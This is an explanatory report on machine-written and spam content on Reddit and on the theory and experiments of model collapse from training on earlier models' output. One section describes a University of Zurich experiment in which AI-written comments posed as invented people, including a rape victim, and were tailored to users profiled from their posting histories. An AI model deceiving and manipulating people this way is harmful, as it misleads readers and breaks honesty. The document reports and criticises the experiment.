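In July 2026 Reddit announced that its automated systems had caught about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first three months of the year. They were also blocking 23 million "spam views" a day, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. These are views that spam would have received if Reddit had not stopped it. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, nevertheless treats the number as a sign that inauthentic activity has increased significantly. According to The Star, Reddit says it is catching more spam because its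 tools have improved, not because spam has grown much.

The 2026 figure of 25,000 a day probably covers only what particular automated systems catch. It can't be a count of all the spam that Reddit removes. According to All Global News' *Reddit Transparency Report*, which summarizes the company's figures for 2020, Reddit's paid administrators removed 85 million items that year, nearly all of them spam or "content manipulation". That is over 230,000 a day, about nine times the 2026 figure.

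Total removals include all content that administrators, moderators and their automated tools take down, for any reason. The 2020 figures below come from the same summary, and the 2023 figures come from Statista's *Number of pieces of content removed on Reddit*. The 2025 figures come from TorrentFreak's *Reddit Reports Resurgence in User Bans over Copyright Infringement* and an earlier TorrentFreak article.

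| Period | Items posted | Items removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, whole year | 3.4 billion, including images | 233 million | 6.9% |
| July to December 2023 | not given | 172.8 million | not given |
| January to June 2025 | over 2 billion | over 158 million | about 8% |
| July to December 2025 | over 2.2 billion | over 150 million | about 7% |

The share removed was about the same in late 2025 as in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. This is mild evidence against a flood of obvious machine-written spam, which would have increased removals. It provides little evidence about spam that looks like ordinary conversation.

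To see why, suppose that spammers make $u$ unwanted posts a day and that Reddit catches a fraction $k$ of them. It removes $R = ku$, and the number left on the site is

$$u - R = R\,\frac{1-k}{k}$$

If 25,000 daily removals were 90% of all unwanted posts, about 2,800 a day would remain. If they were half, 25,000 would remain, and if they were a tenth, 225,000. Users posted about 12 million items a day in late 2025, so uncaught spam would make up between 0.02% and 1.9% of them. A rise in $R$ could mean more spam or better detection. An agency that replaces each deleted post also adds to the removal count every time a replacement is removed.

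The catch rate $k$ therefore matters most, but Reddit has rarely disclosed anything like it. One exception was in 2018, when it banned 944 accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. According to Novaknown, 282 of those accounts had earned any karma, and routine moderation had already removed 145 of these, or 51%, before the investigation began. The rate for such operations in general is probably lower, because this figure leaves out any accounts that the investigation also missed. The figure is also old, and ordinary spammers may be easier to catch than a state-backed operation.

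Reddit also announced that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20%. The Star and Hutchinson report this as a change from a year earlier, while Engadget reports it as a change from the previous three months, which would be a much faster improvement. Exposure is closer to what readers care about than the number of removals, but Reddit can only count exposure to spam it recognizes. Like the browser-extension surveys, this measure also leaves out posts that nobody read.

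Reddit also removes about 100,000 bot accounts a day. PPC Land (2026) first presented this as a sign of the bot problem's size, then added a correction saying the rate was long-standing and not a new increase. Many of these accounts may never have posted, since Reddit tries to stop suspicious accounts as soon as they are created. The number of removals is therefore weak evidence of how much text bots have added to a corpus.

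### Checking for a person, not for human writing

In March 2026 Reddit announced that it would ask accounts to prove that a person was behind them, but only if they showed signs of automation, such as posting too fast. Reddit expects such cases to be rare. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that accounts that fail may face restrictions. Reddit also introduced an "[App]" label for permitted bots, which should make their posts easy to exclude from a training corpus.

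The usual verification method is a passkey, a login credential stored on a device, which the user unlocks with a fingerprint, a face scan or a similar action. PPC Land points out that a passkey indicates a person was present, but not that each account belongs to a different person, so one operator could in principle verify many accounts. Stronger methods include World ID, which scans a person's eyes, and government documents, which Reddit wants to use only where the law requires them.

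The policy deliberately does not cover machine-written text posted by real people. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, called writing with AI "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)", and let each subreddit set its own rules. The policy is a reasonable way to reassure users that they are not arguing with a bot farm, but it is much less useful for selecting training data. A person who pastes in ChatGPT's answers all day would pass the check, so a developer could not assume that posts from verified accounts were human-written.

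### What moderators see

Volunteer community moderators do most of the work of handling such posts. They made more than 52% of the removals on Reddit in the second half of 2025.

Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024), in *AI Rules?*, measured how many subreddits had rules about AI. They collected the rules of more than 300,000 subreddits in July 2023 and again in November 2024, and used a language model to identify those about AI after checking its judgments against their own. Among the 227,737 English-language subreddits present both times, the share with an AI rule rose from 0.6% to 1.2%. Among the largest 1%, it rose from 8.4% to 17.1%.

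The number of rules has grown rapidly, but most are not clearly about text. About 57% concern images or art, and only 6.6% specifically name text, although many others ban "AI-generated content" in general, which would include text. The researchers also caution that communities tend to write rules after an incident or a dispute. A subreddit without a rule may have no machine-written posts, members who already agree about them, or moderators who haven't noticed them. Support communities, for example, were less likely than others to have an AI rule.

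Lloyd and colleagues interviewed 15 Reddit moderators in the summer of 2023. Together, the moderators ran more than 100 subreddits. The researchers chose them because their communities restricted AI content, so their views aren't typical of Reddit. They described fake research posts promoting cryptocurrencies, a ChatGPT bot attack on r/AskHistorians that Reddit's staff had to stop, and users who simply wanted to sound knowledgeable. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive called AI content the most threatening problem there but "not our most common removal, by far". The DataComp-LM filter takes good examples from the same subreddit. If someone built such a filter from newer posts, the writing it favored would partly depend on what these volunteers manage to remove.

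The moderators gave impressions of the trend rather than percentages. Seven thought AI content had decreased after they introduced rules, although nobody checked this independently. One from r/CryptoCurrency said it had been a top concern in early 2023 but had since "calmed down quite a bit". La Cava and colleagues' detector survey found the opposite, with flagged submissions in that subreddit peaking in the third quarter of 2023. The detector may have been wrong, or the clumsiest posts may have disappeared while moderators missed the rest. The r/news moderator who gave the moderator study its title suspected the second explanation.

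Their methods can easily miss machine-written posts or flag human ones. Twelve of the 15 relied partly on telltale phrases or patterns, and six pasted posts into detection tools they did not fully trust. A chatbot can produce a long answer in seconds, while a moderator has to read all of it and perhaps watch the account for a while before deciding. Gilbert, a moderator of r/AskHistorians, writes in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026) that the team has sometimes banned real people it took for bots. Users make the same mistake, and have accused a well-known historian of being an AI. The people accused often have disabilities or speak English as a second language.

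Some of what moderators remove is therefore human writing, and the writers may stop posting altogether. This reduces the variety as well as the volume of training data. Banning a whole subject has a similar effect, because it also keeps out people who know something about it. In 2026, r/programming temporarily banned all content related to language models because of repetitive, low-quality posts (Boran, 2026, *Forget AI slop. We're entering our generative smog era*).

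### The experiment on r/changemyview

Researchers at the University of Zurich directly tested whether people on Reddit notice machine-written comments. Over about four months, their accounts posted 1,783 such comments under invented identities on r/changemyview, where users post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. For some of the comments, a second language model first guessed the age, gender, location and politics of the user being replied to, based on that user's posting history.

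The people who argued with these accounts reportedly did not notice they were bots, and the moderators found out only when the researchers told them after collecting the data. Novaknown reports that the comments won 137 deltas and gives success rates of 18% for the tailored comments, 17% for the generic ones and about 3% for human commenters. But 137 deltas from 1,783 comments is just under 8%. The higher rates presumably use a different base, such as discussions instead of comments, so the claim that the bots were six times as persuasive as people needs some caution.

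The researchers experimented on people without their consent and had the accounts pose as various people, including a rape victim. Reddit's chief legal officer called this "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

The experiment is strong evidence about detection in one respect, because r/changemyview has attentive moderators and users who read replies closely. Both moderators interviewed there in 2023 had little concern about AI. If machine-written comments could go unnoticed for months there, they probably could in most other forums. The deltas also show that approval from human readers doesn't filter out such text, which fits La Cava and colleagues' finding that flagged comments rarely scored lower than others.

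The experiment produced about 15 comments a day on a site that receives millions, and researchers ran the accounts with more care than a spammer would usually take, so it does not show that such comments are common. Novaknown concludes that a significant share of what people read on Reddit is probably not written by its claimed author. Its evidence of cheap votes, cheap accounts and one successful deception shows that faking a user is easy, but not how many people do it.

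### Whether people now post less

The machine-written share of a site also rises when people post less. For example, if 5 posts in 100 are machine-written and human users then post a quarter less, that share rises to 6.6% even if the number of machine-written posts stays the same. The site also produces less human text to collect.

Lloyd and colleagues cite several studies showing that ChatGPT's release reduced visits, active users and the number of questions on Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes the programming site Stack Overflow. The remaining questions became more complex, presumably because people took the simple ones to a chatbot. Later models lose potential training data when these exchanges move from public sites to private chats. Another study found that Stack Exchange's ban on AI content reduced both the number and the quality of questions and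 answers.

Reddit seems to have avoided the decline. One of the Stack Exchange studies, by Gordon Burtch and colleagues, also looked at Reddit communities on similar subjects and found no effect. The researchers suggest that people go to Reddit for company as well as for answers. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* also found no decline in forums where people ask factual questions.

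Reddit's totals also indicate that human posting on the site has probably grown since ChatGPT appeared. Users posted about 9.3 million items a day in 2020 and 12 million a day in late 2025. Assuming none of the 2020 items were machine-written, the human total would have fallen only if more than a fifth of the later items were machine-written. That is several times the share that the large browser-extension surveys found in 2026. The comparison is rough because it ignores the length of posts and counts human spammers as people.

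The protests of 2023 affected old posts more than new ones. Thousands of subreddits closed temporarily that June over Reddit's new charges for API access, and some users protested by deleting their past comments or overwriting them with nonsense. It is unclear how much text disappeared. Pushshift's files up to March 2023 still have the originals, but a crawl made after the protests would have gaps or nonsense in old threads. At least for those threads, an older copy is better training data than the live site.

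## What theory says about training on the output of earlier models

Even a small share of machine-written text could do serious damage if its effects built up. People post a model's output on Reddit, developers train the next model on it, people post that model's output in turn, and the errors could grow with every round. Researchers call this model collapse. Several groups have analyzed it mathematically, using models far simpler than ChatGPT, and their conclusions seem to conflict: collapse is inevitable, it is easy to avoid, or 1% synthetic data is enough to cause it. They disagree mostly because they define "collapse" differently and make different assumptions about what each new model trains on.

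### What counts as collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe model collapse, in which successive models degrade because output from earlier models pollutes their training data. In early collapse, models lose the tail of the data, meaning its rare words, facts and styles. In late collapse, their output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety.

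Other researchers define model collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, many of them only implicit. Under three of these, a model collapses if its error on real data rises at all, rises catastrophically, or keeps rising without limit. Four others concern the model's output: variety shrinks to nothing, rare items vanish, distinct kinds of content blur together, or the model produces things that no real source contains. Under the eighth, extra training data helps less than it should.

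Two groups can therefore disagree about whether the same result shows collapse. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled over five generations and then leveled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, saw the same result as evidence that the models had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped rising. Under either definition, a doubled error would mean a worse model, which is what matters to someone asking whether Reddit has made chatbots worse.

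### Where the errors come from

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error. The main one, statistical approximation error, would disappear with unlimited data, but it arises in practice because a training set is finite and rare things can be missing from it by chance.

Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the data, however much data it is trained on. If the data form two humps and the model can represent only one, the fit will be wrong. On its own, this error occurs only once, because the next model can fit a single hump exactly. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may fail to find the best parameters even with unlimited data and a model that can represent the data.

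These errors can partly cancel or worsen each other. Sampling error is the easiest to calculate, and a bell curve is enough to show how it builds up.

Suppose that the real data are numbers from a Gaussian distribution with variance $\sigma_0^2$. The "model" is just a mean and a variance estimated from $n$ of those numbers. It generates $n$ new numbers, someone throws the old ones away, and the next model estimates its mean and variance from the new ones. Maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting, measures the spread of a sample around the sample's own mean. That mean always lies a little closer to the sample than the true mean does, so the estimated variance is on average too small by a factor of $1-1/n$. After $t$ generations,

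$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t \sigma_0^2$$

With $n = 100$ samples per generation, the models keep 99% of the original variance after one generation, 90% after ten and about 37% after a hundred. With a million samples per generation, they would lose only 0.01% of it after a hundred generations.

The variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1 when the estimate is corrected to be right on average, as in the theorem in Shumailov and colleagues. The average variance across runs stays constant only because the variance becomes very large in a few of them. In a typical run with $n = 100$, about 36% of the original variance remains after a hundred generations. Several of the definitions listed in *Position* depend on averages, but *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the probability of collapse in a single run is more useful, since nobody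 can afford to train a long sequence of large models many times over. Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), proves results of this kind for Gaussians and for linear regression, showing that collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the earlier data are kept.

The estimated mean also drifts. With $n = 100$ and the corrected variance estimate, its root-mean-square distance from the original mean is about one original standard deviation after a hundred generations. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this drift, not the shrinking variance, makes the expected error in the theorem grow without limit. Even in the simplest example, then, loss of accuracy and loss of variety are different problems.

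### How rare items disappear

Language consists of separate words, facts and expressions, so a better example is a single item that makes up a fraction $p$ of the data. The probability that it is missing from $n$ independent samples is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

If a piece of advice appears in one Reddit comment in a million, a sample of a million comments contains it once on average, but 37% of such samples don't contain it at all. A sample of ten million contains it about ten times, and only one such sample in 22,000 doesn't contain it.

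If each generation trains only on the previous one's output, an item that drops out cannot come back, so the chance that it has been lost grows with each generation. Suppose that every model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training sample and then generates a new sample of the same size. Advice expected to appear once in the first sample will be gone by the tenth generation in 84% of cases. If it is expected to appear ten times, it will be gone in 18%.

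The total size of a corpus is therefore a poor guide to what is safe, because even trillions of tokens include many things mentioned only a few times. Total collapse, in which only one item remains, is far less of a worry. It takes longer with a larger sample, and Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing its onset. They do expect models to lose some of the tail, but say it is unclear how much and how quickly.

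The calculation also treats a language model as a table of frequencies. A real model can sometimes infer a rare fact from related ones, or produce a sentence that was never in its training data. It could therefore preserve rare items better than the table does, but it could also invent false ones.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

The examples so far leave out all earlier data. Shumailov and colleagues describe a more general process that can mix in the original data and the previous generation's data, but their theorems assume training only on the newest model's output. A misprint obscured this until *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed it.

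Researchers call this set-up "replace". It describes the internet poorly, because existing data stays online after a model is trained. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compare it with "accumulate", in which each generation's output is added to all the earlier data.

They use linear regression, in which a model learns a set of weights $w$ for predicting a number from $d$ inputs. The first model trains on $T$ real examples that follow a true rule $w^*$ plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Each later model gets the same inputs, but the latest model before it supplies the answers, with fresh noise. Let $u_i$ be the error that the noise in generation $i$ would cause in a fit to that generation's data alone. Its expected squared size is

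$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}$$

which is also the expected error of the first model. Under replace, every model starts from its predecessor's rule and adds a new error:

$$\hat w_n = \hat w_{n-1} + u_n = w^* + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_n$$

The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up and the $n$th model's error, $nE_1$, grows in proportion to the number of generations.

Under accumulate, the model fits $n$ batches of equal size, and the result is the average of what the batches would give separately. The older batches together give $\hat w_{n-1}$, and the new batch gives $\hat w_{n-1}+u_n$. Therefore

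$$\hat w_n = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\hat w_{n-1} + \frac{1}{n}\left(\hat w_{n-1}+u_n\right) = \hat w_{n-1} + \frac{u_n}{n}$$

The new error now counts for only $1/n$ of its size, or $1/n^2$ after squaring, and the total is

$$E_n = E_1\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1 \approx 1.64\,E_1$$

The error never rises more than 64% above the first model's, even though real data make up a shrinking share of the total.

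The table compares these results with two other cases. In one, each model trains only on its predecessor's output, but on more of it each time. In the other, people supply all the new data. The figures are errors relative to the first model, and the all-human figures assume many more examples than inputs.

| Data for each new model | 10th generation | 100th generation | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
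| Replace, same amount each time | 10 | 100 | grows without limit |
| Replace, growing amount | 2.9 | 5.2 | grows without limit, but slowly |
| Accumulate | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |
| All human, growing amount | about 0.1 | about 0.01 | falls to zero |

Keeping the old data stops the error from growing, while generating more text from the newest model only slows the growth. But accumulate still does much worse than the last row. By the tenth generation, the model has ten times as much data as the first one and is still worse, whereas ten times as much human data would have cut the error by about nine-tenths. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse by comparison with the same amount of natural data, and accumulate fails by that standard.

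Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe their set-up as "maximally pessimistic" because it adds no new real data after the first generation. But it is optimistic in another way, because the model can represent the true rule exactly. Its only errors are therefore random, and these partly average out, whereas a mistake that every model makes in the same direction would not.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, find a similar contrast for the Gaussian. If data accumulate, generation $t$ loses on average only a fraction $1/(nt^2)$ of the variance instead of $1/n$, and the amount left in the long run is

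$$\sigma_0^2\,\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n}$$

For $n = 100$ this is 98.4% of the original variance, compared with 37% after a hundred generations of replacement. Even with ten samples per generation, 84% would remain.

They also consider a case between the two, in which each model might train on a fixed-size sample from a growing pool, since developers can't keep training on an ever-larger corpus. In their experiments, the error was higher than with accumulation but lower than with replacement, and it usually leveled off. This case may be closest to what companies do, but Schaeffer and colleagues note that nobody had proved a general result for it. They consider accumulation more realistic than replacement, which is reasonable, although several of them also wrote the papers that support it.

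### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, ask whether a model keeps improving as its training set grows if a fixed share of that set is synthetic. They also use linear regression, but here the synthetic examples follow a wrong rule, not just the true rule with noise. With enough data, the fitted model settles on a weighted average of the two rules. If a share $s$ of the examples is synthetic and $g^2$ is the squared gap between the rules' answers, the model's error is approximately

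$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + s^2 g^2$$

where $n$ is now the total number of examples. More data reduces the first term but not the second, so the error can never fall below $s^2g^2$. The researchers call this strong model collapse, and say that even 1% of synthetic data can cause it.

A small share of synthetic data does set a floor on the error, but the floor may be too low to notice. If the synthetic share $s$ is 1%, the floor is one ten-thousandth of the error that would result from training on synthetic data alone. If $\sigma^2$ and $g^2$ are both 1, the sampling error would not fall to that level until there were 10,000 examples for every input. With a synthetic share of 10%, 100 examples per input would be enough to reach the floor.

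Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that when data accumulate, error stays bounded over many generations. Dohmatob and colleagues show that error stops falling as data are added. Both results can hold for the same sequence of models.

The floor follows from three assumptions: the synthetic share stays fixed as the data grow, the synthetic examples are all wrong in the same way, and the developer gives them the same weight as real ones. A developer who could tell synthetic examples from real ones would do best to give the synthetic ones almost no weight once real data were plentiful. Dohmatob and colleagues also analyze repeatedly mixing fresh real data with the output of the latest model. This restores the benefit of more data, but the result is still worse than training on the real part alone.

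The theory also predicts that poor synthetic data often harms larger models more, because they fit its errors more closely. The effect may reverse for models with enough parameters to fit all their training data exactly. Large language models usually train on far more tokens than they have parameters, so this reversal probably can't be relied on to protect them.

This theory uses "synthetic" unusually broadly, to mean any training data that differ from the real data on which the model will be tested, whoever wrote them. A marketer's invented review would qualify, while a chatbot's correct explanation of a tax rule might not. The theory is therefore at least as relevant to planted marketing and human misinformation on Reddit as to machine-written posts. It is less certain to apply to language models than to regressions. For example, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025)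 reports no such degradation from rephrased web text, though it does for some textbook-style data.

### A toy model of a contaminated platform

None of these results quite describes a site where people and chatbots both keep posting. The following toy model illustrates such a site in a very simplified way, but it is not a forecast.

Suppose that people mention some rare item with a constant frequency $f$. A share $s$ of the platform's text is machine-written, and models mention the item only a fraction $k$ as often as it appears in their training data. Each generation trains on the platform's current text. If $x_t$ is the item's frequency on the platform in generation $t$, then

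$$x_{t+1} = (1-s)f + s\,k\,x_t$$

and the frequency settles at

$$x = \frac{1-s}{1-sk}\,f$$

The next table gives the result for three shares of machine-written text. Detector surveys found about 3% among shorter Reddit items and 13% among longer ones in 2026. The third share, 50%, represents a much worse case.

| Machine-written share, $s$ | After one generation, $k=0.5$ | Settled, $k=0.5$ | Settled, $k=0$ |
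|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 98.5% of true frequency | 98.5% | 97% |
| 13% | 93.5% | 93% | 87% |
| 50% | 75% | 67% | 50% |

At Reddit's present share of machine-written posts, almost all of the loss comes in the first generation, and hardly any comes from feedback between models. People keep mentioning the item, so its frequency never falls to zero. Even if models never mentioned it ($k=0$), its frequency would fall only by the machine-written share. If only models posted, the item would disappear for any $k$ below 1, as in the replace scenario.

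Under the earlier sampling formula, an item expected to appear once in an all-human sample would be missing 37% of the time. If 13% of the text were machine-written and $k=0.5$, it would be missing 39% of the time. A developer could more than make up for this loss by collecting a tenth more text.

The value of $k$ depends partly on how people generate text. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, explain that a low "temperature" setting, which makes a model choose probable words more often, removes rare items from its output. The value also differs between items. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, apply a theory of how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. It predicts that rarer variants of an expression disappear first and that regular forms replace irregular ones. If so, $k$ is lowest for the items already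 most at risk.

The same formula suggests that overused phrases may be a bigger problem than lost ones. If models use a phrase five times as often as it appears in their training data ($k=5$), its frequency settles at 1.14 times the human level when 3% of the text is machine-written, but at 2.5 times when 13% is. This example is less reliable, because a chatbot's favorite words come partly from later fine-tuning and may not become more common each time they appear in the training data. When 20% or more of the text is machine-written, the formula predicts that the phrase's frequency will grow without limit, which is impossible.

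### What selection changes

People don't post everything that a chatbot writes, and other users vote on what they do post. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, show that this sort of selection can matter a great deal. In their theory, a model labels examples as belonging to one of two classes and gets a fraction $p$ of them wrong. A verifier, which may be a person, a program or another model, then keeps a fraction $\phi$ of the correct examples and $\psi$ of the wrong ones. Correct examples outnumber wrong ones in what remains if $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, or

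$$p < p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

With unlimited data, a new model trained on these examples will be perfectly accurate if $p$ is below $p_\star$ and always wrong if $p$ is above it.

The breakdown point $p_\star$ is one-half without selection, two-thirds with a verifier that keeps correct examples at twice the rate of wrong ones, and 1 with a perfect verifier. With a perfect verifier, then, any model that is sometimes right can supply useful data. The sharp switch from perfect to useless depends on unlimited data and a very simple classifier, but an imperfect check can plausibly be enough more generally. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* reaches a similar conclusion for models that retrain repeatedly on their own output, because an outside verifier adds information that the models lack.

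Using a more capable model to select output doesn't always work better. Feng and colleagues explain that the result depends on how well the verifier separates the particular generator's good output from its bad output. A strong model that is wrong about the same things as the generator won't filter out those errors.

Reddit's votes are a doubtful verifier. Detector surveys found that comments flagged as machine-written usually score no lower than others, but this doesn't show whether votes can serve as a verifier, because the theory requires them to favor correct answers, not human ones. Votes may favor correct answers in a forum of experts, but in many other forums people vote for whatever is funny or agreeable. Bought votes could even make selection harmful. If false claims passed a karma threshold at twice the rate of true ones, the breakdown point would fall to one-third.

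The theory also measures only accuracy. A vote threshold can improve the average answer while removing unusual ones, and it can reduce rare material more than machine-written text does. If human comments containing some rare item passed the threshold half as often as other comments, the item's frequency in the corpus would be roughly halved, even without any machine-written text. In the toy model, that frequency would fall by only a third even on a platform that was half machine-written.

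### How well the assumptions fit Reddit

Most of the theorems concern a single line of models, each trained on the output of the last, but the machine-written text on Reddit comes from many chatbots made by different companies. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that such variety helps. In the regression model, if the synthetic data came in equal parts from ten models with independent errors, the errors would partly cancel and the floor would be a tenth as high as with one model. But companies train on much of the same text, and some train on each other's output, which can make their models' errors correlated. If that correlation were 0.5, the floor would still be 55% as high as with one model.

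The theory also usually treats machine-written text as a random sample of a model's output. On Reddit, a person normally chooses the subject, writes the prompt and decides whether to post the answer. The facts that people add to AI-assisted posts should raise $k$ for facts, though perhaps not for style, since the model's polishing may have removed the writer's own phrasing. An automated account that posts whatever the model returns is closer to a random sample.

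Moderation mostly helps because it removes some machine-written text, which lowers $s$. But it also removes some human writing by mistake, partly from people with unusual styles. In the toy model, these mistakes would reduce the human frequency $f$ itself, and no later generation of models could correct that.

The assumption that fits Reddit worst is that new data replaces old. Old threads mostly stay on the site, people still write most of the new ones, and developers can keep using archives from before ChatGPT. Even the accumulate scenario is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that people stopped writing after the first generation. The theorems also mostly concern what happens after a very large number of generations. If it takes about a year for a new model to come out and its text to get into the next one's training data, there have been only about four since ChatGPT appeared.

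Old archives don't help with a new product or a recent event, however, so developers depend on recent posts. A few early machine-written or planted posts could make up much of what is available. The relevant $s$ is then the machine-written share of posts on that subject, which may be far higher than the site-wide average.

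## What experiments with repeated training show

The theory leaves open how large these effects are in actual language models. Researchers have tested this by training a model, having it write text, training a second model on that text, and repeating the process for three to twenty rounds. Models get worse quickly when they train almost entirely on their predecessors' output, and much more slowly when most of the text is human-written. In the experiment closest to Reddit's situation, where one post in sixteen was machine-written, there was almost no change.

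### The Wikipedia experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested model collapse on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained the next generation on these continuations, but prompted every generation with blocks from the real articles.

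When the researchers kept none of the original text for training, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from 20 to 28. The paper elsewhere gives a mean of 34 for models trained on the real articles. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, they saw "only minor degradation". The runs that kept 10% also made ten passes over the data instead of five, so keeping the original text may not explain the whole difference.

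A perplexity of 28 is clearly worse than 20, but OPT-125m scored 115 before any fine-tuning, so the later models had learned a lot about Wikipedia from machine-written imitations of it. Their own writing was worse than their perplexity would lead readers to expect. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails. The models also often repeated themselves. Penalizing repetition roughly doubled perplexity, so repetition alone doesn't explain the decline.

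The benefit of keeping 10% of the original text agrees with theoretical results showing that some outside data can make a large difference. Foffano's *Lost in Retraining* describes work by physicists showing that a single outside data point prevents collapse in one class of simple statistical models. But a model can avoid total collapse and still become noticeably worse.

### How the models wrote their text

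Shumailov and colleagues generated text by beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable one. Chatbots normally pick each token partly at random, which gives more varied text. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested how much the generation method matters. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and a newer small model, SmolLM2, on WikiText-2, and retrained them for nine rounds on continuations produced in six ways.

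Perplexity started at about 29 for GPT-2 and 13 for SmolLM2. The variety score in the table falls as text becomes more repetitive. Human text scores 89.

| Method of choosing tokens | GPT-2 perplexity after nine rounds | SmolLM2 perplexity | GPT-2 variety | SmolLM2 variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable token | 83 | 90 | 1 | 3 |
| Beam search | 78 | 89 | 11 | 3 |
| Random, favoring probable tokens slightly (temperature 0.9) | 45 | 24 | 25 | 24 |
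| Random, from the 50 most probable tokens | 48 | 19 | 70 | 57 |
| Random, from the most probable tokens that add up to 95% | 49 | 22 | 87 | 47 |
| Random, with the model's own probabilities | 59 | 15 | 100 | 92 |

SmolLM2's perplexity rose by about 10% with plain random sampling and became almost seven times as high with beam search. The best-known experiment used beam search, which is one of the most damaging methods and is rarely used for open-ended writing. Sampling is not always safe either. GPT-2's final text under plain sampling was extremely varied, mainly because it no longer resembled anything a person would write.

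Reusing random numbers during sampling can also cause a rapid collapse. Sampling software makes random draws for every token, and a number called a seed fixes the sequence of draws. The widely used program vLLM gives each possible next token $v$, with probability $p_v$, a random number $q_v$ and picks the token with the highest $p_v/q_v$. If a researcher sets one seed for a batch of requests, every text in the batch gets the same random numbers at the same position. A token with a very small $q_v$ then appears at that position in many unrelated texts. Training on these texts makes the token more probable, so if the next round reuses the seed, the token is picked again, with its ratio ahead of the others by a larger margin.

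In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) tested repeated training on eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each round, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, a filter kept 2,100 of the results, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them. When all requests in all rounds used the same random seed, the share of unique four-word phrases in StableLM-2-1.6B's output fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds. It fell only to about 0.95 when the shared seed changed each round, and stayed above 0.99 when each request had its own seed. Seven of the eight models lost variety rapidly with the reused seed and kept it with separate seeds.

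People who paste chatbot answers into Reddit do not share a random seed, so this rapid loss is best seen as a fault in the experimental setup. Liu and Han also found signs of this fault in a published experiment by Kazdan and colleagues with Gemma-2-27B, a much larger model. In one round of the released data, three-quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. Liu and Han did not establish how much this affected the published results and did not check other experiments. The fault can't explain the result of Shumailov and colleagues, who used beam search, which involves no random draws.

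Separate seeds did not prevent every kind of deterioration. Five models drifted slowly, and the perplexity of their output, as measured by another model, rose by between a third and about 100% in three rounds. The other three became incoherent. One of them, Granite-3.3-2B, eventually wrote long runs of symbols in 93% of its samples. The count of unique phrases scored this output as highly varied, so an experiment that measures only variety can miss a complete failure.

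### Keeping the old text

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested both replacing and accumulating data by pretraining small language models from scratch. They started with TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories totaling 470 million tokens. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the earlier text or was added to it. The table gives the results as perplexities, converted from the losses in the paper.

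| Parameters | First model | Fourth model, accumulate | Fourth model, replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 6.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| 12 million | 7.8 | 7.0 | 15.2 |
| 42 million | 6.7 | 5.8 | 12.4 |
| 126 million | 5.5 | 4.9 | 9.3 |

With replacement, the smallest model's perplexity reached 18 by the tenth generation. At a lower temperature of 0.3, it reached about 19,000. With accumulation, the fourth model at that temperature still had a perplexity of 5.8.

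Under accumulation the models improved, even though only a quarter of the fourth model's training text was original. But that model also trained on four times as much text as the first, so the improvement does not show that the machine-written stories were as good as the originals. In a separate run, the researchers replaced the old text but gave each new model as much text as it would have had under accumulation. This lowered the smallest model's perplexity in the fourth generation from 10.9 to 8.8, still well above the 5.7 reached under accumulation. The amount of text therefore explains part of accumulation's advantage, and keeping the old text explains the rest. A model trained on four times as much original text would be a more useful comparison for Reddit, but the experiment did not include one.

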